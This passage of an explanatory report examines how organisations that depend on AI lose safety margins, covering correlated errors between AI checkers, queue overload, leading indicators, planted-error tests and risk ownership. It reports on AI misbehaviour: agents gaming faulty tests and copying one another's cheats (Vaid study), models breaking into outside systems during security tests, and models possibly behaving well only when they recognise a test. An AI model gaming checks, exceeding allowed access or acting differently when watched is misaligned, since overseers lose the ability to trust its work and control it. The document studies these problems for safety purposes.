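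*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were given the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By one standard formula, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, three such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the panel's independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority was right less often than the majority of the best three models (91.5% against 93.3%).

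A test of legal knowledge is closer to the benefits office's problem. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

People's errors seem to be more varied. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compares people and AI more directly, using software bugs of which human reviewers had caught half. The best AI reviewer caught 71.9%, and people and AI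 together caught 82.1%. They would have caught 86% if their misses had been unrelated, and the difference implies a correlation of only about 0.17 between human and AI misses.

A human checker can therefore be worth keeping even if an AI checker is more accurate. Suppose a drafting tool misreads 10% of rule changes. An AI checker that misreads 5%, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the tool's, would leave 4.2% of the changes wrong. A caseworker who misreads 10%, with a correlation of 0.17, would leave 2.5% wrong. The two correlations come from different tasks, so an office would have to measure its own before relying on this comparison.

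Models don't all make the same errors. Across 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, while the errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. But in the forecasting study, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74, so two models that make different errors on some tasks may make similar errors on others.

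Independence is also not enough if the reviewer is poor. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five that worked. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review other models' code, some of it based on wrong assumptions. Seven of the reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Reviewers may struggle partly because they lack information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself.

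### Why one correlation figure can mislead

With three or more checks, even an accurate correlation for each pair doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checks each miss ten of the same 100 errors, and each pair has two misses in common. Two errors get past all three checks if every pair shares the same two misses, but none do if each pair shares a different two. The correlation is 0.11 for every pair in both cases.

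In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 maths problems and used the correlation between each pair's errors to predict, with a formula called a Gaussian copula, how often all 67 would be wrong. The prediction was 2.3% of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would make good models look wrong together. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model got wrong, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model got the same ten wrong. A benefits decision is more like the test without options, because the drafting tool isn't given a list of amounts to choose from.

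The Gaussian copula has misled people before. It calculates the chance that several items will fail together from each item's own chance of failure and a measure of how closely the items are related. Banks, investors and rating agencies used it in the 2000s to price bundles of mortgages. Dekker describes how it reduced the relation between whole pools of loans to a single constant, after which people no longer felt they had to look at the loans. He also quotes a saying from finance that "in a crisis, all correlations go to 1". While house prices were rising, most borrowers who defaulted did so for individual reasons, but when prices stopped rising, many defaulted together.

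Dekker also calls the copula the trigger of the recession, which overstates the equation's role. By his own account, banks earned fees for the number of loans they made and could sell the risk to someone else, so they had reason to lend carelessly whatever the formula predicted. But the warning about correlations applies to the benefits office. If it had compared its tools on last year's claims, it might have found almost no correlation between their errors, because most errors on routine claims come from things like misread dates. That result would have been correct, but the office couldn't have used it to predict how both tools would handle a badly worded amendment. A better test would be to invent 50 new rules, some of them ambiguous, and count how often both tools misread the same one.

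### When everyone uses the same tool

Correlated mistakes can also do harm across organisations, an effect known as *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even without any unusual event and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm either ranks the applicants itself or uses the shared algorithm, and the firms then hire in random order.

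For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's own staff rank her first 60% of the time and second or third 20% of the time each. The algorithm ranks her first 67% of the time, second 18% and third 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices and get her 85% of the time. If both rely on their staff, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm makes a fresh judgement and picks her over the remaining applicant 70% of the time, so one of the firms gets her 88% of the time overall. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both will adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if both had relied on their staff.

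The loss in this example is small, and may usually be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Particular applicants may still do much worse. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, because they were unsuited to the job.

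Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A large supplier can afford more security staff than a small one and can fix a fault for every customer with one repair, although a faulty update can also reach them all at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Suppose two tools from separate small suppliers each have a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. A large supplier could provide both tools with only a 0.5% chance of such a failure, but both would fail together.

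| | Separate suppliers | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tool fails | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| Both tools fail | 0.04% | 0.5% |

The shared supplier is much safer than separate suppliers if the tools do unrelated jobs and either failure would be harmful. But it is about 12 times as dangerous if one tool checks the other, so that serious harm requires both to fail. The benefits office could reasonably have bought its letter-sorting and drafting tools from one supplier, but it needed a different source for its checks.

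### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI systems that start out making unrelated errors can come to make the same ones by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

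When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. At these rates, two agents working alone would both cheat on about 1 in 200 problems (7% × 7%). If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, both would cheat on about 1 in 15 (7% × 94%).

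Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better when they came early. A warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, but once the record showed it as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

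Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because neighbours worked on the same problem and some problems may lead to more cheating than others.

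Two results suggest that the spread has limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so a team that mixed models might include some agents that don't pass the habit on. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't measure how often cheating spreads at work. Cheating could also start without a planted example, though. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat.

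### A queue near its limit

Correlated errors weaken checks however much time people have. When time is short, a little extra work can cause a large problem. Suppose reviewers at a software company can handle 100 changes a day, and λ changes arrive on an average day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(100 − λ) days.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time in the system | In an eight-hour day | Average number in the system |
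|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 48 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 1 hour 36 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 8 hours | 99 |

If each AI coding agent produces five changes a day, 16 agents produce 80. The 17th agent adds eight minutes to the average time a change takes, and the 19th adds 48. The 20th agent brings arrivals up to capacity, and the average backlog then grows without limit. That agent may be as good as the others, so a manager who assessed it alone would find no reason to refuse it.

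The model assumes that changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, and that reviewers work at the same average speed however long the queue is. If changes arrived more evenly, waits would be shorter but would still climb steeply near the limit. The assumption about speed is the least realistic, because reviewers who fall behind may skim, which keeps the queue short but lets more errors through. A company that tracked only waiting times could miss this, so it would also need to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

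### A surge that does not pass

In the simple queue, a backlog from one bad day eventually clears if arrivals fall back below 100 a day. It may never clear if people work more slowly as the backlog grows. Suppose 90 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 100. Once more than 200 are waiting, reviewers can handle only 80, because colleagues keep interrupting them to ask about late changes. The backlog stands at 40. If 150 extra changes arrive at once, it rises to 190 and then shrinks by ten a day. If 170 arrive, it rises to 210 and then grows by ten a day, although the surge is over.

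In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a more detailed model of this kind after studying accidents in which many minor problems arrived together. One was the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb attack had diverted both aircraft to an airport with narrow runways. The KLM crew were running out of permitted working hours, the control tower's messages were garbled, and cloud was drifting across the runway. A trained crew could have dealt with any one of these problems, but they came together, and the KLM captain took off without clearance and hit the other aircraft.

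In the model, unresolved interruptions pile up and cause stress. A little stress makes people work faster, which reduces the pile, but too much makes them slower and more error-prone, so the pile grows and causes more stress. In one simulation, the organisation soon recovered after interruptions arrived at twice the usual rate for one minute, but it collapsed when they arrived at 2.2 times the usual rate for the same length of time.

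In the model, a small surge is enough to make an organisation collapse if it normally works close to its capacity. An organisation that has let experienced staff go may therefore be much more fragile, even if its daily output looks the same. The average workload is also a poor guide to the danger. Rudolph and Repenning ran two simulations with the same average rate of interruptions but twice as much variation in the second, and only the second ended in collapse, after about an hour.

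These results come from a computer model, not measurements of real organisations. The model assumes that people already know how to resolve every interruption, must resolve all of them, and notice their errors immediately. It also relies on the Yerkes–Dodson law, a curve relating stress to performance. The curve comes from experiments with mice and electric shocks, and critics think psychologists have applied it too broadly. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for urgent work lasting minutes or hours, but accept that studies over weeks or months often don't support it. The model therefore fits a hospital ward during an outage much better than the benefits office's five months of wrong payments.

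Rudolph and Repenning also think that people near the tipping point will struggle to notice it, because extra effort has always worked before. They recommend firm rules, like the fixed time at which climbers on Everest must turn back, wherever they are. A company could set a similar rule for its coding agents, such as pausing them whenever more than 50 changes are waiting. Pausing does little harm if the work can wait, but the rule will be hard to follow if the company has come to need the agents' output every day.

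## How slow deterioration can be noticed in time

A software company can count the changes waiting for review, so it can tell when its reviewers are near their limit. Most of the margins an organisation loses as it comes to depend on AI are harder to see. Managers often watch the number of incidents, which can stay low for years while the risk rises.

Suppose the benefits office used to make a serious error once every ten years on average, and retirements and new tools have raised this to once every three. If errors arrive at random, the chance of three years without one has fallen from 74% to 37%. The office could still easily go three years without a serious error, and its managers would take this as a sign that nothing had changed. They would have to count errors for about 20 years to tell the two rates apart with much confidence.

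The other signs are spread across the office. One team knows how accurate the letter-sorting tool is, another knows how many drafts the checking tool sends back, and the personnel department knows who has retired. Each figure can look acceptable to the people who see it. Nobody has figures for the tools that staff use without approval.

A *leading indicator* is a measurement that shows risk is rising before any loss occurs. The office needs leading indicators and someone who sees all of them.

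### The assumptions behind an approval

Companies, especially in the oil and chemical industries, have spent decades looking for safety indicators that would work anywhere, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of small leaks. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, thinks the search has achieved little. She proposes that each organisation work out its own indicators from the assumptions on which its system's safety was based.

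One of her examples is TCAS, a device that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that there would be no more than 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so somebody has to watch the traffic and order new calculations if it gets heavier. Applied to an AI tool, the procedure would go like this:

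1. List the assumptions that made the approval safe, including assumptions about what people would do.
2. Ask how each one could become false.
3. Decide how and when to check it.
4. Write down what to do if the check fails.
5. Name the person who will check and the person who will act.

In the second step, Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, because she distrusts estimates of how likely failure is. Boeing, for example, assumed that a certain problem with the 787's lithium-ion batteries would occur once in ten million flight hours. It occurred twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the expected rate. But many assumptions could plausibly fail, so the list gets long. An early version of the method, applied to a new safety authority at NASA, produced a list of 250 risks, though most did not need continual checking.

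The fourth step comes before anything has gone wrong because people tend to explain away bad news when acting on it would be expensive. A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why the fifth matters. The designers of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had assumed that pilots would obey it even if a ground controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but Leveson reports that it had not had two at night for some time, and that the airline's training had been wrong for much longer. Apparently either nobody had the job of checking the training, or whoever had it did not do it.

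### Three assumptions at the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office now has caseworkers read every draft, as well as using its checking tool. It might write down these three assumptions, among others:

| Assumption | How it could become false | Check | Threshold | Response | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers read every draft properly | The number of drafts grows | Drafts per caseworker, every week | More than 100 a day, or about four minutes each | Limit the number of drafts | Head of appeals |
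| The drafting and checking tools make different mistakes | A supplier changes its model | 50 invented rule changes, every three months | Both tools misread the same three or more | Decide claims under new rules by hand | An analyst from outside the team that runs the tools |
| Staff could decide urgent claims without AI | Caseworkers leave or lose practice | A drill every three months | Fewer than 58 cases a day | Recruit and train caseworkers | Personnel manager |

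The last threshold is higher than the 40 urgent claims that arrive each day because the office's capacity would keep falling until help arrived. Suppose the number of cases that staff can decide by hand each day is falling by two a month, and recruiting and training a caseworker takes six months. The office would lose capacity for another 12 cases a day during those six months. It could lose six more before it even noticed the problem, because drills are three months apart. It therefore has to act when its capacity falls to 40 + 12 + 6 = 58 cases a day. An office that can decide 60 a day by hand is already close to that threshold.

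The threshold for the tools is a compromise between missed problems and false alarms. If each tool misreads one rule in ten and their errors are unrelated, a threshold of three shared misreadings among the 50 rules will raise a false alarm only about 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same threshold will detect the problem only about half the time. A threshold of two would detect it 77% of the time but would increase the false alarm rate to 9%. The office could also invent more rules, which would take longer but improve the test without this trade-off.

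### Measurements for AI agents

Carlucci and colleagues suggest several measurements that AI companies using their own coding agents could take to see whether safeguards are weakening. Other organisations could use most of these measurements too. Each misses some problems, and staff under pressure could make its results look better than they should.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses | How people could game it |
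|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | Reviewers with too little time | Reviewers who have time but trust the AI too much | Combine several changes into one |
| Time from alert to action | Slow approvals and neglected queues | Problems that set off no alert | Close alerts without investigating |
| Number and age of exceptions to the rules | Temporary permissions that became permanent | A looser rule that makes exceptions unnecessary | Replace an old exception with an identical new one |
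| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviews that have become superficial | Mistakes that the people rechecking would also miss | Choose easy changes for the sample |

An average response time can hide the delays that matter most. If staff act on 95 of 100 alerts within five minutes but take ten hours to act on each of the other five, the average is about 35 minutes. An agent can do a lot of damage in ten hours, so a company should report its slowest responses as well as the average. Even 35 minutes could be too long. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how quickly agents act.

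The two measurements are harder to game together than separately. A team that combines five changes into one will seem to have a lighter review load, but its reviewers will probably miss more problems, and the sample should show those misses. This check works only if the same person sees both figures and someone outside the team picks the sample.

Carlucci and colleagues write that current AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose figures like these. Publishing all of them could help attackers, for example by revealing which activity nobody monitors, so the researchers recommend that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The researchers had no such data themselves, so they could not say what value would be safe for any of the measurements.

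### Planted errors

A reviewer's workload is only indirect evidence of how many mistakes the reviewer catches. An organisation can measure this directly by planting errors in the real work without telling reviewers which errors were planted.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors, because with only five, a bad result could easily be bad luck. Suppose caseworkers used to catch 90% of wrong drafts, and the office wants to know if this has fallen to 70%. It plants 20 errors and decides to investigate if caseworkers miss five or more. If they still catch 90%, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm. If they now catch only 70%, the test has a 76% chance of detecting the decline.

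Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones get through. If caseworkers catch 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones in the same month, they are probably catching about three quarters of all errors. That would mean there were about 40 real errors, and about ten of them reached claimants.

If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, this estimate will make the caseworkers look better than they are. The office could plant errors that the drafting tool has made before, but a new law can produce a kind of error that nobody has seen. Managers who want a good score can plant obvious mistakes, and caseworkers can warn one another that a test is under way. The office also needs a reliable way to remove any planted errors that caseworkers miss, or it will send wrong decisions to real people.

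### Switching the AI off

Planted errors test only whether staff can catch the AI's mistakes. To test whether staff could do its work, the office can turn the drafting tool off and count the claims they decide correctly by hand. The office may also discover practical problems, such as outdated forms or a manual process that only one person remembers.

Turning the tool off for a half-day drill delays claims. If 100 claims arrive during the drill and staff decide 30, the other 70 have to wait. Once the tool was back on, the office would need seven working days to catch up at ten extra cases a day. The office could instead have caseworkers decide a random tenth of each day's claims by hand all year. This would keep them in practice and delay fewer people, but it would not show how they cope when they have to handle all the claims at once.

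A short drill can also overstate how well people would cope with a long outage. They can skip lunch and postpone other work for an afternoon, but not for six weeks. A manager can make the result look better by announcing the date in advance, choosing a quiet day or borrowing staff from another office. And because everyone knows the tool is off, a drill doesn't test what would happen if it kept running and began to make mistakes.

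### Amazon's outages in early 2026

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called a large group of engineers to a meeting about recent outages. Ars Technica reproduced the start of the story in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

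*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had suffered four severe incidents in a week, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg adds that an early version of the document traced the pattern back to the third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

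Amazon disputes much of this. It says the incidents were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI, and says its systems let a user's mistake spread further than it should have. GeekWire reports that Amazon gave a similar explanation for a disruption to its cloud business the previous December, which it blamed on badly configured access controls.

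Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident is plausible, but the AI tool still contributed, along with the engineer, the old page and the weak limits on what one person could change. Without AI, the same engineer might have found the page and made the same mistake, or might have noticed its date or asked a colleague. Amazon could have listed "the documents our AI tools read are up to date" as an assumption and checked the age of the pages before anything broke. The briefing note instead describes a trend in outages, which people can see only after the damage has begun.

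The Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). Such a rule is an obvious response to a run of outages, but it may not help.

Suppose a company's senior engineers review 80 important changes a day and catch 80% of the flawed ones. Another 40 AI-assisted changes go live each day without their approval. If 5% of all changes are flawed, the engineers miss 0.8 flawed changes a day and never see another two, so 2.8 get through. The company then sends them all 120 changes but gives them no extra time. If they now catch only 60% of the flawed changes, 2.4 a day will get through, slightly fewer than before. If they catch 50%, three will get through, which is more than before. Even at 60%, the number they miss among the 80 important changes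 doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 a day.

Amazon's senior engineers may have had little time to spare after the company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that several engineers said the cuts left their units with more urgent incidents to deal with each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. Comparing the number of changes each senior engineer reviewed before and after the cuts would help show whether senior engineers could realistically have signed off on more.

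Limiting how much of the website one change can affect would not give anyone more to review. Roytburg reports that a senior vice president at Amazon planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. This could mean releasing changes more slowly, which could give engineers more time, or requiring more approvals, which would have the same problem as sign-off.

### Watching many organisations at once

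Organisations that share a weakness may all fail to notice it. Each of 50 banks might know that it uses a certain AI model without knowing that the other 49 do. A regulator could find out by asking them all, but financial regulators have only begun to ask.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 on how they monitor AI. It received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority collect data on the use of AI, but fewer than half do so every year and none do so more often. The use of AI is growing so quickly that even an annual survey can be well out of date by the time anyone reads it.

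Most of the data cover the use of AI rather than dependence on it. Only a few authorities ask how critical an AI system is to a firm, and the FSB doubts that a survey is enough to find out. The answers also depend on how firms define terms. If two banks adapt the same outside model, one may report it as a supplier's model and the other as its own. A regulator relying on their answers would then miss the shared weakness it was looking for. Suppliers are often outside a financial regulator's authority.

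Some members suggested asking fewer questions more regularly. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and credited the survey's simplicity. A regulator interested in dependence on AI might ask only which models a bank uses for its critical work, who supplies them, and how long the bank could manage without them.

Regulators can also look at public databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which the FSB lists as a source on cyber incidents. These databases have the weakness of all incident counts, and also leave out anything that nobody has noticed or reported. The benefits office would not have appeared in one until after the tribunal's ruling.

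Even a company that searches its own records can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A chart of the totals would have shown a rise from three to four between July and September, although the fourth incident was months old.

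### When a good result is weak evidence

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raise a more basic problem in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a risk higher than the company claimed. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

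A test that usually gives the same answer in safe and dangerous conditions provides almost no information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a company would assess the risk as low 95% of the time when it is low and 80% of the time when it is high. If the company assesses the risk as low, the chance that it is high falls only from 20% to 17%. The manager at the benefits office had the same problem, because the monthly reports looked normal whether or not the drafts were right.

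Jurkovic and colleagues did not show that Anthropic's methods had missed anything. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not remove anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safe in both conditions.

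A company could test whether a method detects danger by building a model with a known fault, hiding it among ordinary models, and asking the people who assess the models to pick it out. This test has the same weakness as planting errors in drafts, because a fault that someone designed may be easier to find than one that nobody expects.

### Whether indicators drift too

People under pressure to relax a safeguard may also relax the measurement that would reveal the change. This happened before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The plant stored a toxic chemical that had to be kept cool. Leveson reports that when staff turned off the refrigeration unit, probably to save money, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning.

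A threshold can change for good reasons, such as better evidence about what is dangerous. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Whether such an update makes a safeguard stricter, looser or just clearer depends on the old wording and the reasons for changing it. An organisation can make this easy to judge by keeping the original threshold next to the current one. Alaska Airlines' last extension of its greasing interval, for example, looks much worse beside the manufacturer's original advice than beside the interval it replaced.

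A threshold is also much less useful if informed people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. In November 2026, METR published another review, this time of the risks from AI that automates AI research, after Anthropic had given it extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "More than 100 drafts per caseworker" leaves less room for disagreement than "caseworkers have too much to read", although some important dangers are hard to express as a number.

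The objection therefore supports protecting indicators rather than abandoning them. A change to a threshold is a written decision with a date, so an auditor can find it far more easily than a gradual loss of skill. Leveson suggests that people outside the project may need to do the monitoring, since managers with deadlines have a reason to ignore warning signs. These outside monitors could also be required to approve any change to a threshold.

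### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

There is little evidence that indicators predict accidents. Leveson writes that NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and that none helped to predict the accident. She thinks they failed because NASA gathered whatever might be useful without a systematic method, but the case also gives reason to doubt that tracking more indicators makes an organisation safer.

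In a modest trial at a drinking-water plant, Dokas and colleagues used a method related to hers to find 43 warning signs. Staff were already using six of them, and they adopted 14 as important enough for the plant's safety system. The trial shows that the method can suggest warning signs that experienced staff find useful, but it doesn't show that any of them would have predicted an accident.

Bhopal and Challenger are better examples of people discovering a false assumption and then failing to act. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found most of the practices that later led to it, including leaking valves and faulty gauges, but the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them. Before Challenger, tests had shown that the shuttle's O-rings could not be relied on as independent backups for each other. Leveson reports that nobody recorded this in the database at the NASA centre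 where managers made the launch decision. In both cases, the warning didn't reach someone who would act on it.

These examples come from known disasters, so they have the same weakness as the case histories of drift. Many plants may have had equally bad audits and no disaster. Even when a very good indicator flags a plant, an accident usually won't follow. Suppose one of 1,000 chemical plants has a major accident each year, and an indicator flags 100 plants, with an 80% chance that the one that has the accident is among them. A flagged plant is then about 36 times as likely to have an accident as an unflagged one, but more than 99% of flagged plants have no accident that year. Managers who repeatedly see flags without accidents may conclude that the indicator is wrong and raise its threshold.

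A benefits office can test its indicators against wrong payments, which are much more common than disasters. Each month, it could record how many planted errors its caseworkers catch, then have experts recheck 500 randomly chosen payments. If caseworkers tend to catch fewer planted errors in months with more wrong payments, the office has good evidence that the catch rate is a useful indicator. If not, it should find a better one for deciding whether the drafting tool is safe to keep running.

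## Who can own a risk that is spread across many decisions

Even good indicators help only if somebody acts on them. The benefits office had a director, a benefits manager and a complaints team while it was underpaying 3,000 households, and its suppliers had their own staff. For five months, none of these people stopped the drafting tool, and each could have truthfully said that their own part of the work looked normal.

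### Duty, information and authority

A *risk owner* is a named person or body with the duty, information and authority to act on a risk. Duty means that acting is part of the owner's job, so doing nothing counts as a failure. Information means that the owner learns of the danger in time to act on it. Authority means that the owner can switch off a tool, delay a purchase or hire someone without first persuading a colleague whose targets would suffer.

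At the office, the benefits manager could suspend the drafting tool but received reports that looked normal. A clerk who had opened forty letters about earnings in one morning would have had the information but no power to suspend anything. The office could test whether a risk has an owner by taking one danger, such as both tools misreading the same rule, and asking who has to act, how that person would find out, and what they could do the same day. If the duty to act, the information and the power to act belong to different people, nobody owns the risk.

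Ownership is different from blame, which is a judgement that someone did less than they should have. An owner who acts sensibly on good information can still suffer a loss without deserving blame. Ownership is also different from legal liability, which determines who has to pay or face punishment. A contract can move liability to a supplier, but the supplier still won't know that the earnings rule has changed, and compensation paid in October comes too late to keep a family from losing its home in March.

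### Many hands and the nearest human

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands" and rejected two common solutions. Holding the person at the top responsible for everything ignores what that person could know or control, and holding the whole organisation responsible leaves no individual responsible.

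Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed, and accepting ignorance as an excuse only if they had no reason to know better. Under this approach, the director of the benefits office shares responsibility for the loss because they let caseworkers go, as does whoever bought the checking tool without asking what it ran on. That seems fair, but it divides responsibility after the loss has happened. In a later article (2014), Thompson put more weight on the people who design an organisation, since they decide whether anyone will be in a position to prevent the next failure.

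The blame often goes to whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense. A caseworker who has two minutes to approve each draft would be in this position, because their name would be on any wrong decision that reached a newspaper.

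However, the idea can excuse too much, because a person who is convenient to blame may also have done something wrong. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and that the company's safety culture was inadequate. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She fits Elish's description, but police had also concluded that she was streaming a television programme on her phone.

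### Four possible owners

The simplest arrangement is to make someone responsible for each tool. That person knows the tool well, hears about its errors first and can usually turn it off the same day. The owner of the drafting tool probably had the best chance to prevent the loss, by retesting the tool when the amendment took effect. But the office had approved it based on a test that nobody was required to repeat. The other three owners would have seen letters going to the right queues, a normal share of drafts sent back and fair summaries of complaints. None of the four would have decided whether to replace a caseworker who retired, so all four could have managed their own tools properly while the service became more fragile.

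The office could instead assign the risk to the benefits manager, who runs the whole service and would then be responsible for households getting the right money on time. A manager with enough authority could have kept two experienced caseworkers, insisted on a different model for the checks, or had someone work out ten claims by hand after the amendment. The main weakness is that the same manager usually has to keep costs down and clear claims quickly. Each new tool helps with that every month, whereas a weak fallback may cause trouble only once in ten years. The manager also can't see that another service in the same organisation relies on the same model.

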